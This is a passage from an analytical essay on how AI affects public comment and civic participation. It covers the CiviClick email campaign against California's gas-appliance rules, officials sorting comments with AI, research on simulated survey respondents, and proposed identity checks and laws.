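The emails came from a campaign by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant who had hired CiviClick, which bills itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not answer the *Los Angeles Times* when it asked who had paid.

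He said more in a sponsored interview with Campaigns and Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. He said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its database. Halfway through, the agency amended the rules, and its staff noted that people were commenting on the old version. A residents' association would have had to persuade all its members to write again, but CiviClick ran a second round that produced three times as many emails as the first.

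Agency staff had grown suspicious because one email thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule his own staff had written, and several came from the same CiviClick address under different names. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of those knew nothing about the emails. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people, who all denied writing the emails, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026).

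This is good evidence that some of the emails were false, but it can't show how many. Even if the five who replied were a random sample, three out of five would be consistent with a true share of false emails anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They probably weren't, since people whose names were forged have more reason to reply. Associations of California cities and counties later told legislators that "many" people had disowned the emails when the agency checked, but only three had told the agency this.

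CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company did not use AI in this campaign, although it offers AI tools to clients. The company says its software asks people how a policy would affect them and turns their answers into a personal email. Futurism found that the company also advertised an "AI powered automatic message generator" with "auto-randomizing" text. Clients could use this feature, but the advertisement does not show that Klink's campaign did.

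Nobody has established that AI generated the emails or that they swayed the board, though the title of Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* states both. The article itself says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly had some influence on the board. Klink said CiviClick made "the ultimate difference", but he was helping to advertise it at the time. By his count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. For the rules to pass, at least two of the seven board members who opposed them would have had to change sides.

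### Smaller campaigns

A campaign may not need thousands of emails. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 letters to the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator came from a software company that uses AI and was hired by the Bay Area Council, a business group. The letters asked for more study of a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. In spring 2026, the regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year.

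The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 between April and June 2026. The council did not say what the money was for. It can't have paid for all the letters in advance, because Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) had already described, in March, at least ten emails sent without people's consent.

Two North Carolina county commissioners found a similar problem in 2025 when they answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and the constituents did not know what the commissioners were talking about. Writing back is a good way to check a dozen letters, but it is very slow for 20,000.

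*Winning at the Statehouse*, by the advocacy company CiviClick, advises clients that legislators' offices count a thousand identical emails as one item, while a hundred personalised ones often change votes. It cites a 2015 survey in which 92 per cent of congressional staff said an individual email would have some influence on an undecided member, and 94 per cent said the same of a visit in person. Staff presumably trusted individual emails because somebody had taken the time to write them. AI can now make such an email as easy to produce as a form letter, but a visit still takes a day.

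### Officials who read with AI

Officials can use AI to cope with the volume of comments. *AI Already Is in Your Public Comment* (Santa Monica Next, 2026) is a first-hand account by an official who had promised residents to take every comment seriously, and then received more than 250 before one meeting, many in the last 24 hours. The official used AI to pick out letters that departed from an organised template or adapted it to the sender's own concerns. This was a sensible way to look for effort, but it would also pick out letters personalised by software.

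The British government has built a tool called Consult that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In 2025 it tried the tool on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials had. A good summary might include an unusual argument that a tired official would have missed. But it could also reduce a patients' group's six-month campaign to one line in a table, next to a theme from comments that somebody generated with AI in an afternoon.

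### Simulated respondents

Officials and pollsters could even ask AI what people think instead of asking them. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a start-up called Aaru polled simulated voters and wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win narrowly. Many conventional polls were wrong in the same way.

Researchers have tested how closely simulated answers match real ones, with very mixed results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, gave the language model GPT-3 short descriptions of real survey respondents and asked how each would vote. Its answers correlated at about 0.9 with the real votes in three presidential elections. This was an easy test, because most Americans who identify with a party vote for it.

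For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play survey respondents and rate how warmly they felt towards various social groups. The average ratings were close to real ones, but the simulated people disagreed with each other too little. When the researchers estimated how ratings varied with characteristics such as age and party, 48 per cent of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real data, and about a third of those pointed in the wrong direction. A government that relied on such a survey might know roughly what the country thought but misjudge which people were angry.

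AI models can simulate a person's answers more accurately when they have more information about that person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to an AI model. The model matched about 69 per cent of that person's answers to a standard social survey. When people repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the model was 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves.

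That result does not seem to hold for every kind of question. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built simulations of people who had each answered about 500 questions, then compared each simulation with the real person in 19 new studies. The correlation averaged only about 0.2. All four studies used models that are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

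Associations have some influence because they know what their members think, and accurate simulations would weaken that influence. A minister who could learn nurses' views from a simulation, for example, would have less reason to meet their union. The union could still call a strike, but a residents' group that had only its members' opinions to offer would lose more of its influence.

### Cheaper work for small associations

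AI can also help people take part. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 453 professionals, including grant writers, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those who had it took 40 per cent less time, and evaluators rated their work 18 per cent higher. A tenants' group with no staff could use AI to draft a grant application or translate a notice for neighbours who don't speak English. A national lobby could already pay people for this work, so small groups may gain more.

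In Britain, Hannah and Paul George estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours dealing with the planning system to oppose a development near their home. They then created Objector, which scans a planning application for grounds to object and writes the letters and speeches. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes Objector as a cause of concern because such tools could overwhelm planners. That concern seems right, though Objector also gives ordinary residents something close to a planning consultant. If everyone has one, councils will receive far more objections than they can answer.

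Campaigns still need money even when drafting is cheap. Clevinger credited much of his success to Klink's fundraising and said that advocacy campaigns mostly fail for lack of money and planning.

AI has also helped groups discuss politics. Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about gun control and had AI suggest politer ways to phrase their messages. The conversations improved without anyone having to change their mind about guns. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that reads the opinions of a small group, drafts a joint statement and revises it after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided. But the mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the comparison somewhat favoured the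 AI.

Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried something similar with a real public in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents of the city and its county proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's, casting more than a million votes. AI helped sort about 4,000 ideas, and more than half of them won at least 80 per cent support. A town meeting could not have handled so many people and ideas. But people agree fairly easily on a wish list, and residents didn't have to decide which ideas to pay for or whose street would get a new road.

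### Opinions and organisation

In *AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and Han (2025) argue that research on AI and democracy relies on strong, often unstated assumptions. Much of it treats democracy as a way to collect opinions, or to improve them by having randomly chosen citizens deliberate. Farrell and Han think democracy also needs publics, meaning groups of people who recognise that they have something in common and are organised well enough to act on it. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell complains that many people in AI would like a democracy without politics.

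Their example of the limits of deliberation is France, where President Macron set up citizens' assemblies to address discontent. In the best known, which began in 2019, 150 randomly chosen people spent months on climate policy. Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", then rejected some, and the government weakened many others. The members graded the government's response 3.3 out of 10. A union could have responded with a strike, but the assembly's members didn't represent anyone they could ask to strike.

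Organised groups can overrepresent people with money. The organised opponents of the Californian heater rules included estate agents and chambers of commerce, which had more money than most of the residents affected by the pollution. Choosing a citizens' assembly at random is a good remedy for that bias. A sensible government might use such an assembly to find out what informed citizens want, but citizens would still need organisations to make the government listen.

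AI might strengthen those organisations or weaken them. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), Han compared local branches of American associations and found that the most active ones gave members real responsibility and taught them to lead, as well as asking them to sign things. If AI writes every letter and plans every meeting, it will save a branch's volunteers a lot of tedious work, including much of the work that used to turn them into leaders.

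### Identity checks and meetings

Some American agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). In September 2026, California passed a law under which AI systems do not count as members of the public in the state's main open-government laws (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, provided they don't send many more than an ordinary person would.

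The first provision may change little, because no California agency was treating AI as a person. The ban on impersonation is more useful, but it covers only impersonation using AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban wouldn't have applied to the campaign that inspired it.

Agencies could instead check that each commenter exists and agreed to the message. Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the Californian law partly because officials might have to question people to find out whether AI was involved. Californians have the right to comment at local meetings under an alias, which matters to a tenant complaining about her landlord. Asking only for a postcode, as some planners suggest, would put off fewer people but stop hardly any fraud, since anyone with a list of names probably has the addresses too.

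An identity check also can't restore the lost signal of effort. It would have caught Kenneth Langsam's comment, but it can't show whether a living person spent an evening writing a letter or approved one with a click. Verified comments would still be worth having, but they would be more like signatures on a petition.

Speaking at a meeting in person still takes effort. About 250 people joined the Californian board's meeting, online or in the room, and Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) says the speakers all seemed real. But meetings favour people with free time. Einstein, Glick and Palmer studied planning meetings around Boston and found that speakers were older than other residents and more likely to be men and homeowners. Only about 15 per cent spoke in favour of new housing. When the same researchers looked at online meetings during the pandemic,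 the speakers were about as unrepresentative as before, even though the change should have helped parents and shift workers.

Companies can also fake a crowd, but it costs more. In 2017 and 2018, some of the supporters at New Orleans council meetings about a gas power plant proposed by the utility Entergy were actors, who earned about $60 for attending and $200 for giving a speech. That is over a hundred times what the broadband industry paid for each fake comment, and the actors also had to show their faces. Reporters found some of them, and the council fined Entergy $5 million but let it build the plant.

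Officials who stop trusting the comments they receive may listen more to associations they already know. A union can show how many people pay dues every month, and a church can show how many come on Sunday. That would help old organisations with members and seriously hinder a new tenants' group that has so far only written letters.
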